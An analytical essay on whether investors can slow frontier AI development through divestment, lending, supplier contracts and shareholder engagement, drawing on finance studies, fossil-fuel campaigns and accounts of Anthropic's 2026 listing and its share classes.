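The middle column is close to Berk and van Binsbergen's results. An earlier version of their paper, quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022), estimated that investors holding over 80 percent of all investable wealth would have to take part to produce a change of more than 1 percent. The right-hand column is more encouraging for investors considering a boycott. Because an AI lab's shares are volatile and have few close substitutes, a boycott of a given size costs the lab about nine times as much. A boycott by 2 percent of investors still achieves very little.

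Even a noticeable rise in the cost of capital may not reduce the money raised. If a company will pay its owners C next year, and the payment will grow at a rate g forever, investors who require a return r will pay

Price = C / (r − g)

Suppose r − g is 5 percentage points for the AI lab in the table. If 20 percent of investors boycott it, the gap widens to 5.4 points and the price falls by about 7.5 percent. The lab can then raise the same amount by issuing 8 percent more shares, so its computing budget stays the same.

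### What happened to share prices in practice

Berk and van Binsbergen tested their prediction on the FTSE USA 4 Good Index, which the world's largest social index fund tracks. When a company joined or left the index because of its social or environmental record, its share price and cost of capital barely changed.

The boycott of apartheid South Africa was a much bigger campaign. About 150 educational institutions had divested by the end of the 1980s, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) measured how investors reacted to the pressure. Part of the study covered ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986, according to TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008). Teoh, Welch and Wazzan found little discernible effect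 on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's financial markets. One explanation they offered was that shares had mostly moved from responsible investors to indifferent ones.

Their main explanation was that the companies did very little business in South Africa. A bank that earned 1 percent of its profits there had little to lose, whatever campaigners did. This limits what we can learn from the study about AI, because frontier models are nearly the whole business of a lab like Anthropic. The study also measured only the financial effects of the boycott, but campaigners mostly hoped for political ones.

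Some researchers have found larger effects. *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk* (Luo and Balvers, 2015) argues that investors earn a substantial premium for holding shares that others shun, and that this premium isn't limited to the shunned companies. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2023) cites work by Gormsen and colleagues on managers' calls with investors. That work found that managers of polluting companies believed their cost of capital had risen by 2.6 percentage points relative to clean companies between 2016 and 2021.

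That is almost 600 times the effect Berk and van Binsbergen calculated. The two figures measure different things, since managers may have been reacting to expected climate laws as well as divestment, or may have been wrong. But managers decide what to build based on what they think capital costs, so an AI lab might cut back if its head believed that protests had made capital expensive, even if that belief was wrong.

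### Loans and private money

Exit has more effect when a company soon needs money from a particular source. A company never has to repay its shares, but when a loan falls due, the borrower has to persuade the lender to renew it or find another. Only a few banks may know the borrower well and be able to lend enough. A private funding round is similar because the money goes straight to the company and only a limited number of investors are able or invited to take part.

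Hartzmark and Shue cite two studies of lending, by Kacperczyk and Peydró and by Green and Vallee, among the evidence that concerned investors have already made capital more expensive for polluters. They call the overall conclusion contentious because other investors may offset the effect. Banks can also shift their lending abroad, as Cojoianu and colleagues found for oil and gas.

AI labs depend on debt more than their accounts show, because the companies that build their data centres borrow heavily. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some suppliers rely on outside financing to buy chips. If that financing became unavailable or more expensive, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic IPO demand exceeds available shares multiple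 times* reports that other AI infrastructure and data companies postponed their listings in 2026 as interest rates rose and investors sold AI operators' shares and bonds.

That sell-off suggests where expensive capital does damage first, although nobody was selling in protest. A bank that refused to lend to a new data centre might delay a lab's computing by months if the builder had no other lender ready, whereas a pension fund that sold shares in the lab worth as much as the loan would probably cause no delay. The bank couldn't easily choose which lab to slow, though, because a data-centre company can lease the same building to several customers.

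### When dearer money makes a company worse

If a boycott does raise a lab's costs, the lab might cut either its most dangerous work or its safety work. Hartzmark and Shue studied a similar question in polluting companies, using emissions data from 2002 to 2020. Companies in the dirtiest fifth emitted on average 261 times as much per dollar of revenue as those in the cleanest fifth. When capital became more expensive, the dirty companies emitted even more per dollar of revenue, while the clean companies' emissions hardly changed.

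One of their examples is Martin Marietta, an American supplier of building materials. Between 2016 and 2019 it invested in cleaner production, which cut its emissions from 0.84 to 0.77 tons per ton of cement. If financial trouble forced it to undo this, it would emit about a million more tons of carbon a year. That is 30 times the annual emissions of Travelers, an insurance company that green investors favor.

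This is because expensive capital makes companies impatient. Suppose an AI lab can either rush out a product that will earn $10 million every year, or test it for longer and earn $5 million next year, with earnings then growing by 5 percent a year as customers come to trust it. By the price formula above, both plans are worth $100 million if investors require a 10 percent return. If they require 12 percent, the rushed product is worth $83 million and the careful one only $71 million.

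But the next frontier model is also a long-term investment. A lab spends billions on training before the model earns anything, so if capital became more expensive, the lab might postpone training and rely on revenue from its existing models. An investor whose main fear is more capable AI would consider that a success. A large rise in the cost of capital could stop the biggest training runs, but a weak boycott could be worse than none, because a small rise might do little except reduce safety work.

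Hartzmark and Shue studied ordinary changes in financing costs and assume that companies would react to boycotts in the same way. In the 2023 version of their paper, they accept that depriving polluters of capital isn't counterproductive for investors who only want the industry to shrink. In the 2024 version, they say that the overall effect depends on the investor's aims and on other forces, such as the reward a company might expect for reforming.

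### How much one backer could have taken from Anthropic

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 allows a rough estimate of how much one investor's refusal to buy shares would matter. The company priced its shares at $83, above its advertised range of $70 to $78. The public offering raised $93.5 billion after the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares (Nairametrics, *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option*, 2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. Anthropic had predicted in its prospectus that it would keep about $117 billion after fees, according to Protos (2026).

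Investors wanted far more Anthropic shares than they could get. Orders covered the offering twice by the end of the first day of investor meetings and six times by the end of the third, according to Reuters' sources, cited in UA.News' *Anthropic’s $64bn IPO six times oversubscribed*. Bloomberg later put demand at nearly seven times the shares available, in a report Hindustan Times published as *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. All these figures come from unnamed sources.

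If the ratio of seven refers to the 825 million shares originally on offer, investors ordered up to 5.8 billion. Anthropic and its co-founders sold 1.127 billion to the public, so the sale would have fallen short only if investors behind about four-fifths of the orders had withdrawn. Real demand was probably lower than the orders suggest, because investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order. But even if investors wanted only a third of the shares they ordered, demand was still 1.7 times the number sold.

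A fund that refused $1 billion of shares would therefore have withheld about 0.9 percent of the $117 billion, and other buyers would almost certainly have taken its place. Bankers had told new investors that existing backers would come first and that some buyers would get fewer shares than they wanted, so any shares an existing backer declined would have gone to one of those buyers.

Refusals by the largest buyers would have mattered more. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of shares, or 8.5 percent of the total, and all seven private buyers together supplied 22 percent. But $12.5 billion of their money had already been promised. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that Google's purchase of about $10 billion counted toward financing it had agreed to provide, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted toward an earlier commitment to buy shares as Anthropic installed AMD chips. If Google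 and AMD had stayed out of the sale, Anthropic would have had less cash that day but could have drawn the same money later, provided it met the conditions.

A refusal could also have lowered the price for everyone, but even if it had cut what buyers would pay by a tenth, Anthropic could still have sold every share at $83. The shares opened at $111.50, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic eleva a 93.500 millones de dólares su salida a bolsa* (2026), and closed that day at $97.17. A price a tenth below that close would still have been above $87. At the closing price, Anthropic's own shares in the public offering would have brought in about $15.6 billion more than at $83. The next day the shares fell back close to $83 before closing at $88.91, but Anthropic had already set its price.

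Refusing to invest could slow the work only a little. If nobody replaced the missing money, the $117 billion were all Anthropic had to spend for a year, and progress were proportional to spending, withholding $1 billion would delay the lab by about three days and withholding Nvidia's $10 billion by about a month. Both figures are overestimates, because Anthropic also has revenue of nearly $17 billion a quarter, and part of any computing it didn't buy would probably go to a competitor.

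Anthropic will need much more money in the long run. Zinner reports that it has about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. The listing comfortably covers that first year, even without Nvidia, but not the whole $900 billion. Future investors and lenders could therefore have more influence than those who refused in November, particularly if Anthropic's revenue growth slows.

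### The first investors in a new lab

Berk and van Binsbergen think refusing to fund a profitable project achieves little, because many other investors will fund it. They expect investors to achieve much more by funding a worthwhile project that ordinary investors would reject, since it would not otherwise happen. Their example is money for good causes, but a concerned investor who funds a new AI lab when nobody else will has just as much influence, whether the result is good or bad.

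How much Anthropic's early backers mattered depends on whether other investors would have funded the company in 2021 without them. Jaan Tallinn, one of those backers, believes they would have. One of his critics has argued that Anthropic would have been harder to start without him and Dustin Moskovitz, and that it could have lost much of its early support if the wider community of people worried about AI had opposed it. The same critic later accepted that venture firms were already interested enough for the founders to raise a few hundred million dollars.

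The reported refusals suggest the opposite. If 21 of 22 venture firms turned Anthropic down, each firm had perhaps a 1 in 22 chance of saying yes. The founders would then have had about a 60 percent chance of finding another backer if they approached 20 more firms, and about a 90 percent chance if they approached 50. These estimates assume that the firms decided independently, but venture investors copy one another and probably shared doubts about a company with no product. A single new backer might also have invested far too little to replace a $124 million round.

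The search for other investors would also have taken time. A lab that starts six months late may lose researchers to other employers and never catch up, or it may start with less money and still grow once investors become more willing to fund it. Investors became far more willing to fund Anthropic, which by May 2026 could raise $65 billion in one private round at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic 2026). Tallinn's $124 million round was about a thousandth of the company's net proceeds from its listing, but everyone in that round could together have delayed or prevented the lab by refusing to invest, and nobody had that power in November 2026.

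On balance, Anthropic would probably have found some money elsewhere in 2021, but not necessarily as much or as soon.

### Investors who also supply the lab

A lab can replace a supplier's money much more easily than the supplier's chips or data centres. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). The computing contract was worth at least six times Microsoft's investment. If Microsoft had signed the contract without investing, Anthropic could have looked for up to $5 billion elsewhere. Replacing the contract would have been harder, even with Microsoft's investment, because Anthropic would have needed a large amount of computing capacity when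 other labs wanted it too.

Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic after the listing and Google owned 13.4 percent, before the banks' extra shares slightly diluted both stakes. Amazon's stake alone was worth around $200 billion at the offer price, more than twice the size of the public offering. Selling it quickly would push the share price down sharply, and Anthropic would have to issue more shares to raise the same amount in its next sale. But none of the $117 billion would leave the company, and Amazon's computers would keep running Anthropic's models for as long as the contract lasted.

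A supplier's contract may limit how fast it can leave, and breaking the contract could lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic also buys from several suppliers. Five of the seven private buyers at the listing already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. It even buys computing capacity from SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI. According to Protos, an unnamed customer whose spending matches Anthropic's provided more than a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If a competitor is willing to supply the lab, one worried supplier can delay it but is unlikely to stop it.

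The delay could still be long, because a new data centre takes far longer to build than a share sale takes to arrange. A supplier that also sells the lab's models to its own customers could reduce the lab's revenue by stopping those sales. So a strategic investor that wants to slow a lab would do better to refuse the next contract than to sell its shares. But it would lose a very large customer, so it is unlikely to refuse unless it is truly frightened or wants to help a lab of its own.

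### Who decides when a lab raises money

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman ruled out a stock-market listing for OpenAI that year. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports that he called it an "ill-advised moment" and said the company had work to do on safety and alignment. OpenAI therefore appears, on the surface, to be turning down money from public investors because of safety concerns.

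The decision was a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than it might seem. When the company announced in June that it had filed confidentially for a listing, it said that some of the things it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be public in 2027, but might list earlier if business went well. Altman therefore gave up a possible early listing, not one with a fixed date. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) also quotes Friar as saying that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March "gives us flexibility".

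OpenAI also kept raising money after postponing its listing. In early November, Nairametrics reported that the company had secured another $11 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Altman's concern about safety may be sincere, but the delay changed when and from whom OpenAI raised money, and there is no sign that it left the company short of computing power.

Altman could make this choice because investors were competing to fund OpenAI. A lab in that position can decide when to sell shares, how many, and which investors to invite. It can wait for calmer markets, or avoid public shareholders for another year, without slowing its research. That would change if private investors became scarce, as they were for Anthropic in 2021. As things stood, an investor who wanted the postponement to slow OpenAI would also have had to refuse the private rounds and persuade most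 of the others on Altman's list to refuse too.

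## What engagement has achieved in fossil fuels and other industries

Selling shares seldom slows a company, but that doesn't show that keeping them works better. The case for staying depends on evidence that companies change because their shareholders ask them to. Most of that evidence comes from listed companies, which investors have pressed for decades about pollution, working conditions and how boards are run.

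### One asset manager's records

The best-known study, *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2012), uses a large asset manager's private files to examine 2,152 attempts to change practices at 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. Each attempt was a series of letters, calls or meetings about one issue. It counted as a success if the manager recorded a "milestone", meaning that the company had made the requested improvement.

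In one case, the manager asked a company in March 2005 whether it planned to report on its social and environmental record. The manager sent a letter in August, left a voicemail in October and filed a shareholder proposal in November. In May 2006, the company published an interim report as part of a deal to withdraw the proposal, and the manager recorded a success. In another case, a technology company's announcement of new environmental commitments counted as a success. An engagement could therefore count as a success without any measured fall in pollution.

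By this standard, 18 percent of the attempts succeeded, according to Karakaş's (2015) summary of the paper's final version. The success rate was 24 percent for requests about corporate governance and 13 percent for environmental and social ones. A successful attempt typically took a year. The table shows some of the 2012 version's results by issue.

| Subject of the request | Attempts | Success rate |
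|---|---|---|
| Transparency and performance | 102 | 20.6% |
| Biodiversity | 45 | 15.6% |
| Board structure | 71 | 15.5% |
| Labour standards at suppliers | 27 | 14.8% |
| Executive pay | 77 | 14.3% |
| Sustainability disclosure and reporting | 62 | 4.8% |
| Climate strategy | 22 | 4.5% |
| Emissions management and reporting | 26 | 0% |

Only one of the 22 requests about climate strategy succeeded. Requests for sustainability reports did hardly better, even though a report costs a big company very little. The numbers are too small to rank the issues with confidence, and more than half of all attempts were in categories labelled "other". Some requests were still under discussion when the records ended in 2009, and the study counts them as failures. None of the named issues involved asking a company to shrink its main business.

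The manager owned only about 0.1 percent of the average company it targeted, and in the 2012 version the size of its stake did not predict success. Companies agreed more often if they had a reputation to protect and could afford the change. Karakaş adds that working with other investors or interested groups helped, especially with environmental and social requests. This is mildly encouraging for a small shareholder in an AI lab, since the labs care about their reputations.

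Shareholders also profited from the successes. In the year after the first contact, shares in the targeted companies did 2.3 percent better than those of companies of similar size. They did 7.1 percent better after successful attempts and no better after failed ones.

Pension funds often cite results like these to show that engagement pays. But managers may have agreed only to the requests they expected to be profitable. Dimson and colleagues reasoned that, if so, well-run companies would have gained more, because they should be better at picking profitable requests. They found no such pattern, though the test is indirect. Either way, requests that raised share prices are a poor guide to what happens when investors ask an AI lab to give up revenue.

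### The cost of saying yes

*Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?* (Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 64 works on how investors change companies. Five of them measured how often companies did what shareholders asked, and found success rates from 18 to 60 percent. The rates are hard to compare because some investors asked for much more than others, and one large concession may be worth more than several small ones.

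The review found that requests for more expensive changes, such as a costly reorganisation, were less likely to succeed. Cost may also explain why environmental requests had the lowest success rates and governance requests the highest.

Kölbel and colleagues judged engagement to be the best-supported way for investors to change companies. At the time, they could find no study that traced a change in a company's conduct to concerned investors buying or selling its shares. They expected engagement to bring gradual improvements rather than a transformation. In their view, investors can help spread good practices through an industry, but a change as big as ending its carbon emissions also needs laws, such as taxes on pollution.

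### Companies that would have changed anyway

A success rate is weak evidence of an investor's influence if the companies would have changed anyway. Investors have limited time and like to report victories, so they may pick companies that seem ready to agree. Some may even know what a company is about to announce. The ideal test is to choose at random which companies to approach, and one pair of researchers did this.

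*The Impact of Climate Engagement* (Heeb and Kölbel, 2024) reports an experiment with a provider of climate-themed share indices. Heeb and Kölbel randomly selected 300 of 1,227 companies that had no science-based climate target, meaning one that matches what climate science requires. The provider wrote to those 300, encouraging them to commit to a target to stay in its indices. After a year, 21.0 percent of the companies that were sent a letter had committed, compared with 15.7 percent of those that were not.

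The letter made the difference at roughly one company in 19, which is a good result for so little effort. About three-quarters of the companies that committed after receiving it would probably have done so anyway. Without the second group for comparison, the provider could have claimed a success rate of 21 percent.

Heeb and Kölbel credit the combination of a feasible request and a believable threat to leave. The threat was a published rule under which, according to their 2025 slides on the experiment, a company without a verified target loses part of its weight in the index every year. But the rule applied to both groups, so the experiment measured the effect of a personal reminder, not of the threat itself. The exchange-traded funds that followed the indices held only about $100 million, less than $100,000 for each company in the experiment, though institutions with more than $1 trillion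 also licensed the indices.

A later summary, Kölbel and Heeb's *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action*, reports that the letter raised the share of companies with a target or a commitment by 6.4 percentage points within two years and cut companies' reported emissions by about 18 percent after four years. The extra targets, at about 19 of the 300 companies, can hardly explain such a large fall. Even if all 19 had cut their emissions to zero, the average fall across the 300 would have been only about 6 percent. Either the letter also changed what other companies did, or the estimate is too high.

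### The biggest investor coalition

Climate Action 100+ is a much larger joint effort by investors to press companies. It began in December 2017 with 225 investors and had more than 700 by 2023, when its members managed $68 trillion and owned on average 19.5 percent of the companies they targeted. It lists successes on its website, including progress by the German power company RWE in phasing out coal, but the list can't show whether RWE would have done the same without pressure from investors.

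*Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2026) compared the targeted companies with other large polluters before and after the coalition began. It found no significant effect on how much the targeted companies disclosed about the climate or how much carbon they emitted per unit of output, such as a ton of steel. The targeted companies did set more ambitious emissions targets for 2035 and 2050, but not for 2025.

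The way the coalition chose its targets allowed a further check. The coalition took its first 100 companies mechanically from a ranking of the world's largest emitters. In an earlier version of the paper, Hastreiter (2025) shows how arbitrary such a ranking is, since only 46 of the coalition's companies were in the top 100 of a rival database. In 2018, investors added 61 more companies by hand without publishing their criteria.

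The improvement in targets came mostly from the hand-picked companies. Their 2050 targets became more ambitious by 1.16 standard deviations, a measure of how much companies in the same industry normally differ. The first 100 companies' targets improved by 0.42 standard deviations, which was only weakly significant. Hastreiter suggests that investors may have chosen "easy wins", but he also offers a kinder explanation, that choosing companies likely to respond is part of doing the job well. The hand-picked companies also had about half the market value of the first 100 on average.

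Hastreiter found no good evidence that companies changed more when the coalition owned a larger share of them, which weakens the view that concerned investors only need greater numbers. He works at a research centre that supplies the coalition with data, so he had no obvious reason to play down its achievements.

Chuah and colleagues, by contrast, found in 2025 that the targeted companies had cut their carbon intensity, particularly in countries with more climate laws. Hastreiter objects that they left out the emissions from customers burning the companies' fuel and measured emissions against revenue, which can make an oil company look cleaner when the price of oil rises. When he tried a revenue-based measure himself, he still found no significant effect. The coalition didn't explicitly ask for lower emissions until 2023, and most of his data is from before then, so an effect could still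 appear.

### Three new directors at ExxonMobil

The most famous victory for engagement on climate change came at ExxonMobil, the largest American oil company, in May 2021. Engine No. 1, a small hedge fund founded the year before, owned about 0.02 percent of the shares and nominated four candidates for the 12-member board. It argued that Exxon had wasted money on poor projects, lacked directors with outside experience of the energy business, and had no credible plan for a world that used less oil. Exxon had lost $22 billion in 2020, when the pandemic reduced demand for fuel, so even shareholders who didn't care about the climate had reason to be unhappy.

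Three of the four candidates won. Engine No. 1 had almost no votes of its own, but CalPERS, CalSTRS and other public pension funds supported it. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds, also backed at least some of its candidates. Together, the three held about a fifth of Exxon. Index funds can't sell shares in protest, but their votes decided who sat on Exxon's board.

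Exxon's business changed much less than its board. In January 2022, the company announced that it aimed to reach net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which leaves out the emissions from the fuel it sells, the larger share. In October 2023, it agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a large Texas oil producer, for about $60 billion. Exxon's output rose from the equivalent of about 3.7 million barrels of oil a day in 2021 to 4.3 million in 2024, and in December 2024 it planned to reach 5.4 million by 2030.

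Exxon also became more hostile to climate activists. In January 2024, it sued two activist investors, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, after they proposed faster emissions cuts. They withdrew the proposal, but Exxon continued the case. CalPERS responded by voting against the entire board that May, but the other shareholders re-elected every director.

Much of Engine No. 1's complaint was that Exxon wasted money, so it would be unfair to call its campaign a complete failure. Exxon made a record profit of about $56 billion in 2022, though mainly because energy prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine. Three directors out of 12 couldn't order the company to produce less oil, and most of the shareholders who elected them had never asked for that. Exxon might have expanded even faster without them, but nobody can test this.

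### The Church of England gives up on oil

The Church of England Pensions Board, which manages clergy pensions, spent years trying to change oil companies as a shareholder. The Church was a founding member of Climate Action 100+, and the Pensions Board helped lead the coalition's talks with Shell. In December 2018, Shell made one of the biggest concessions investors had ever won from an oil company. It agreed to set short-term targets for the carbon emitted per unit of energy it sold, including emissions from its customers, and to link executives' pay to those targets.

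In July 2018, the Church's General Synod, or national assembly, had also set a 2023 deadline for its funds to sell their shares in any fossil-fuel company that wasn't prepared to align with the Paris Agreement, the international treaty to limit global warming. To judge this, the funds would draw on the Transition Pathway Initiative, a research project the Church had helped to found, which compares companies' plans with climate goals. The Pensions Board later looked for plans consistent with 1.5 degrees of warming, the treaty's stricter goal.

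In February 2023, BP weakened its plan to reduce oil and gas production by 2030, from a 40 percent cut to 25 percent. In June, Shell said it would keep oil production steady until 2030 instead of letting it fall each year. Later that month, the Pensions Board announced it would sell Shell and all other oil and gas companies that fell short of its standard. Its chief executive, John Ball, said the reversals at BP and Shell had undermined confidence in the industry's ability to change. The Pensions Board decided to focus on companies that use oil, such as carmakers, in the hope of reducing demand.

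Neither company restored its earlier plans after the Pensions Board sold its shares. Shell loosened its climate targets again in March 2024, and BP dropped its planned production cut in February 2025. The Pensions Board was far too small for its sale to hurt either company financially. But holding shares hadn't prevented the first retreat, and neither had a deadline that Shell had known about for five years. Once oil became more profitable, keeping its plan would have hurt Shell more than losing a respected critic did.

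### What kind of request is a slowdown?

Shell agreed to set targets and change how it paid its executives, but not to keep reducing its oil production. Exxon's shareholders elected new directors, and the company went on to buy more oil fields. In both cases, investors changed how the company was run more easily than the size of its oil business. The Sullivan Principles, a code of fair employment for American companies in apartheid South Africa, likewise set standards for how companies operated there but did not require them to leave.

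The larger studies support this pattern only indirectly. They suggest that expensive requests fail more often, but few of the investors they cover asked a company to shrink, so the success rate for that request is unknown. They also give little reason to think disclosure is easy to win. The asset manager in the *Active Ownership* study rarely obtained sustainability reports, and Climate Action 100+ had no measurable effect on what its targets disclosed. A request for better procedures may have a fair chance of success at best.

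A request to slow frontier AI development could cost a lab little or ruin it, depending on the terms. Asking a lab to publish its safety tests is like asking an oil company to report its emissions. Asking it to hold back a finished model for two months while outsiders test it would cost it some revenue. Asking it to stop training more capable models is close to asking Exxon to stop looking for oil. The lab may find this harder to accept than Exxon would, because an oil company can sell from its existing fields for many years, while a lab could lose customers to a rival's better model within months.

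In other respects a lab might find it easier to agree. A pause can end, and the lab can keep selling its existing models in the meantime. If its rivals paused too, it would lose much less business to them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on AI companies to slow down, so an investor who asked Anthropic to support a joint slowdown would be asking for something he says he wants. A law that bound every lab would further reduce each lab's losses, which is one reason for investors to press labs about their lobbying as well as their research.

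Some requests seem procedural until they start to cost money. For example, investors might persuade a lab to promise not to release any model that fails a certain safety test. Making the promise costs almost nothing, but if the next model fails, keeping the promise could cost billions of dollars, and the lab will be tempted to rewrite the test. BP and Shell abandoned their climate plans in much the same way, when oil profits rose and the plans became expensive.

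Companies also seem more willing to make promises about the distant future. The targets that improved under Climate Action 100+ were those for 2035 and 2050, when most of today's managers will have retired. A lab might likewise agree to stop at a level of capability it doesn't expect to reach for years. Investors would learn more about their influence by asking for a limit on the next model and watching whether the lab keeps to it when a competitor releases first.

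## What investors in AI labs have been able to change

Researchers have counted how often investors' requests to other companies succeed and fail, but nobody can yet do this for AI labs, because investors and labs talk mostly in private. The people involved also have reasons to exaggerate or play down what an investor achieved. But in a few cases, enough is public to compare the investor's rights with what the investor asked for and what happened.

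### A board seat for $30 million

In 2017, Open Philanthropy agreed to give OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI was then a non-profit with no shares to sell, but Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. OpenAI's founding backers had already pledged about $1 billion, so Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to matter more than the money. It hoped to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

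Few outside funders of a frontier lab have held a right as strong as a vote on OpenAI's board. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, and no shareholders could overrule them. Microsoft later committed $13 billion without getting a vote on that board.

Karnofsky stayed until 2021. In those four years, OpenAI created a profit-making arm, took $1 billion from Microsoft and trained GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times the size of its predecessor. Anthropic's founders left towards the end of that period. Karnofsky may have opposed some of OpenAI's decisions, supported them or made them safer. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, and that her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI, was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. These ties probably gave Karnofsky better information than most directors get, but made it harder for outsiders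 to judge whether he was independent.

The grant shows that a concerned funder could gain formal power cheaply while a lab was young. There is no public evidence that this power changed any particular decision.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft and other investors had no votes on the board, but they pressed for his return. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

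### What Anthropic's early backers could do

When Jaan Tallinn returned to the Manifold podcast in 2026, host Steve Hsu said he thought Tallinn had a permanent observer seat on Anthropic's board, and Tallinn didn't correct him. Hsu asked whether Tallinn had helped persuade Anthropic to delay its Mythos model, and Tallinn answered "not directly". He said each stakeholder had "less and less voice" as the company and its board grew. He also said decisions came so quickly that he found them hard to follow without living nearby.

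An observer has no vote, so the seat is only as useful as the information it provides. If Tallinn could no longer keep up with events, the seat had lost much of its use. He could still call Anthropic's leaders, but whether they listened would depend on their goodwill.

Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, invested far more in Anthropic than Tallinn did. It paid about $500 million in 2022 for roughly 8 percent of the company, but its shares carried no voting rights. Dario Amodei later said he had seen enough warning signs about Bankman-Fried to keep him off the board.

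FTX went bankrupt later that year, and in 2024 the people winding it up sold the shares for about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer was a fund owned by Abu Dhabi. If the shares had carried ordinary votes, FTX's creditors and then a foreign state could have gained a say in a frontier lab. Bankman-Fried had also presented himself as worried about AI risk. A lab that gives votes to investors because they seem to care about safety can misjudge them, and can't control who buys their shares later.

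Other investors did have a formal say before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes a board of seven seats. Ordinary shareholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei. A trust created by Anthropic could fill four seats, one of which was empty. Investors with voting preferred shares, which usually get paid before ordinary shares, elected the last director, Yasmin Razavi, whose firm Spark Capital had led the 2023 funding round. Luke Muehlhauser, the safety researcher Tallinn had wanted on the board, was no longer a director.

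Razavi's seat came with some protection against dilution: if Anthropic issued certain kinds of new shares without her approval, other investors would receive compensation. Under an older version of the company's charter, some decisions, listed in an unpublished agreement, needed the approval of either 61 percent of the directors or the investors' director. There is no sign that Razavi's rights covered the testing or release of models.

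### Five classes of shares

Anthropic replaced this arrangement when it listed in November 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late version of the prospectus, describes five classes of common stock, only one of which investors could buy in the public offering.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other shareholders | General matters, with one vote a share and 49.9 percent of the total | Yes |
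| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the total from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

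The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The other three are elected by a general vote, which the co-founders can win with their Class F share. So the Class A shareholders, who have paid for most of the available votes, can't elect any director without the co-founders' help.

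The co-founders' control doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Each could give away 98 percent of their shares and keep the same say (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Issuing more stock doesn't dilute the Class F share either. Each co-founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

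Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, according to The Tech Portal, but their Class N shares give them no say in general votes. Any influence they have comes from supplying the company with computing power and selling its models. If Amazon sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, they would generally become Class A shares, giving the buyer voting rights that Amazon lacked. All Class A shares together would still carry only 49.9 percent of the vote.

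### What an outside shareholder can decide

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic should let outsiders test every new model for two months before release. If 90 percent of Class A votes support the proposal, it gets about 45 percent of the total and fails. Even with every Class A vote, it gets 49.9 percent and fails unless the co-founders use their Class F share to support it. Anthropic's rules for general matters give the co-founders this control, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* confirms that it extends to shareholder proposals.

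The co-founders also have many of the Class A votes. According to prospectus figures reported by Financial Express, they held about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them in September 2026, including some stock options and other shares they didn't yet own outright. The base offering sold 980 million shares.

Outside shareholders can decide a vote if the co-founders tie, because the Class F share then follows the split among Class A votes. Seven co-founders who all vote yes or no can't tie, so one would have to abstain or leave. If the remaining six split three to three, a 60 percent majority of Class A votes would win. A fund that hoped to influence Anthropic through its vote would therefore need to persuade some of the co-founders first, and they might then be able to win without the fund's votes.

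The Class F share disappears if fewer than three of the seven co-founders remain in their jointly owned company for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then gain control over ordinary votes, but the trust would still choose most of the board. According to KSL, the directors would serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. To replace all three directors not chosen by the trust, shareholders might have to win votes at several annual meetings.

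Outside shareholders have a few legal rights. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and against its stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue to enforce this balancing duty if they own at least 2 percent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

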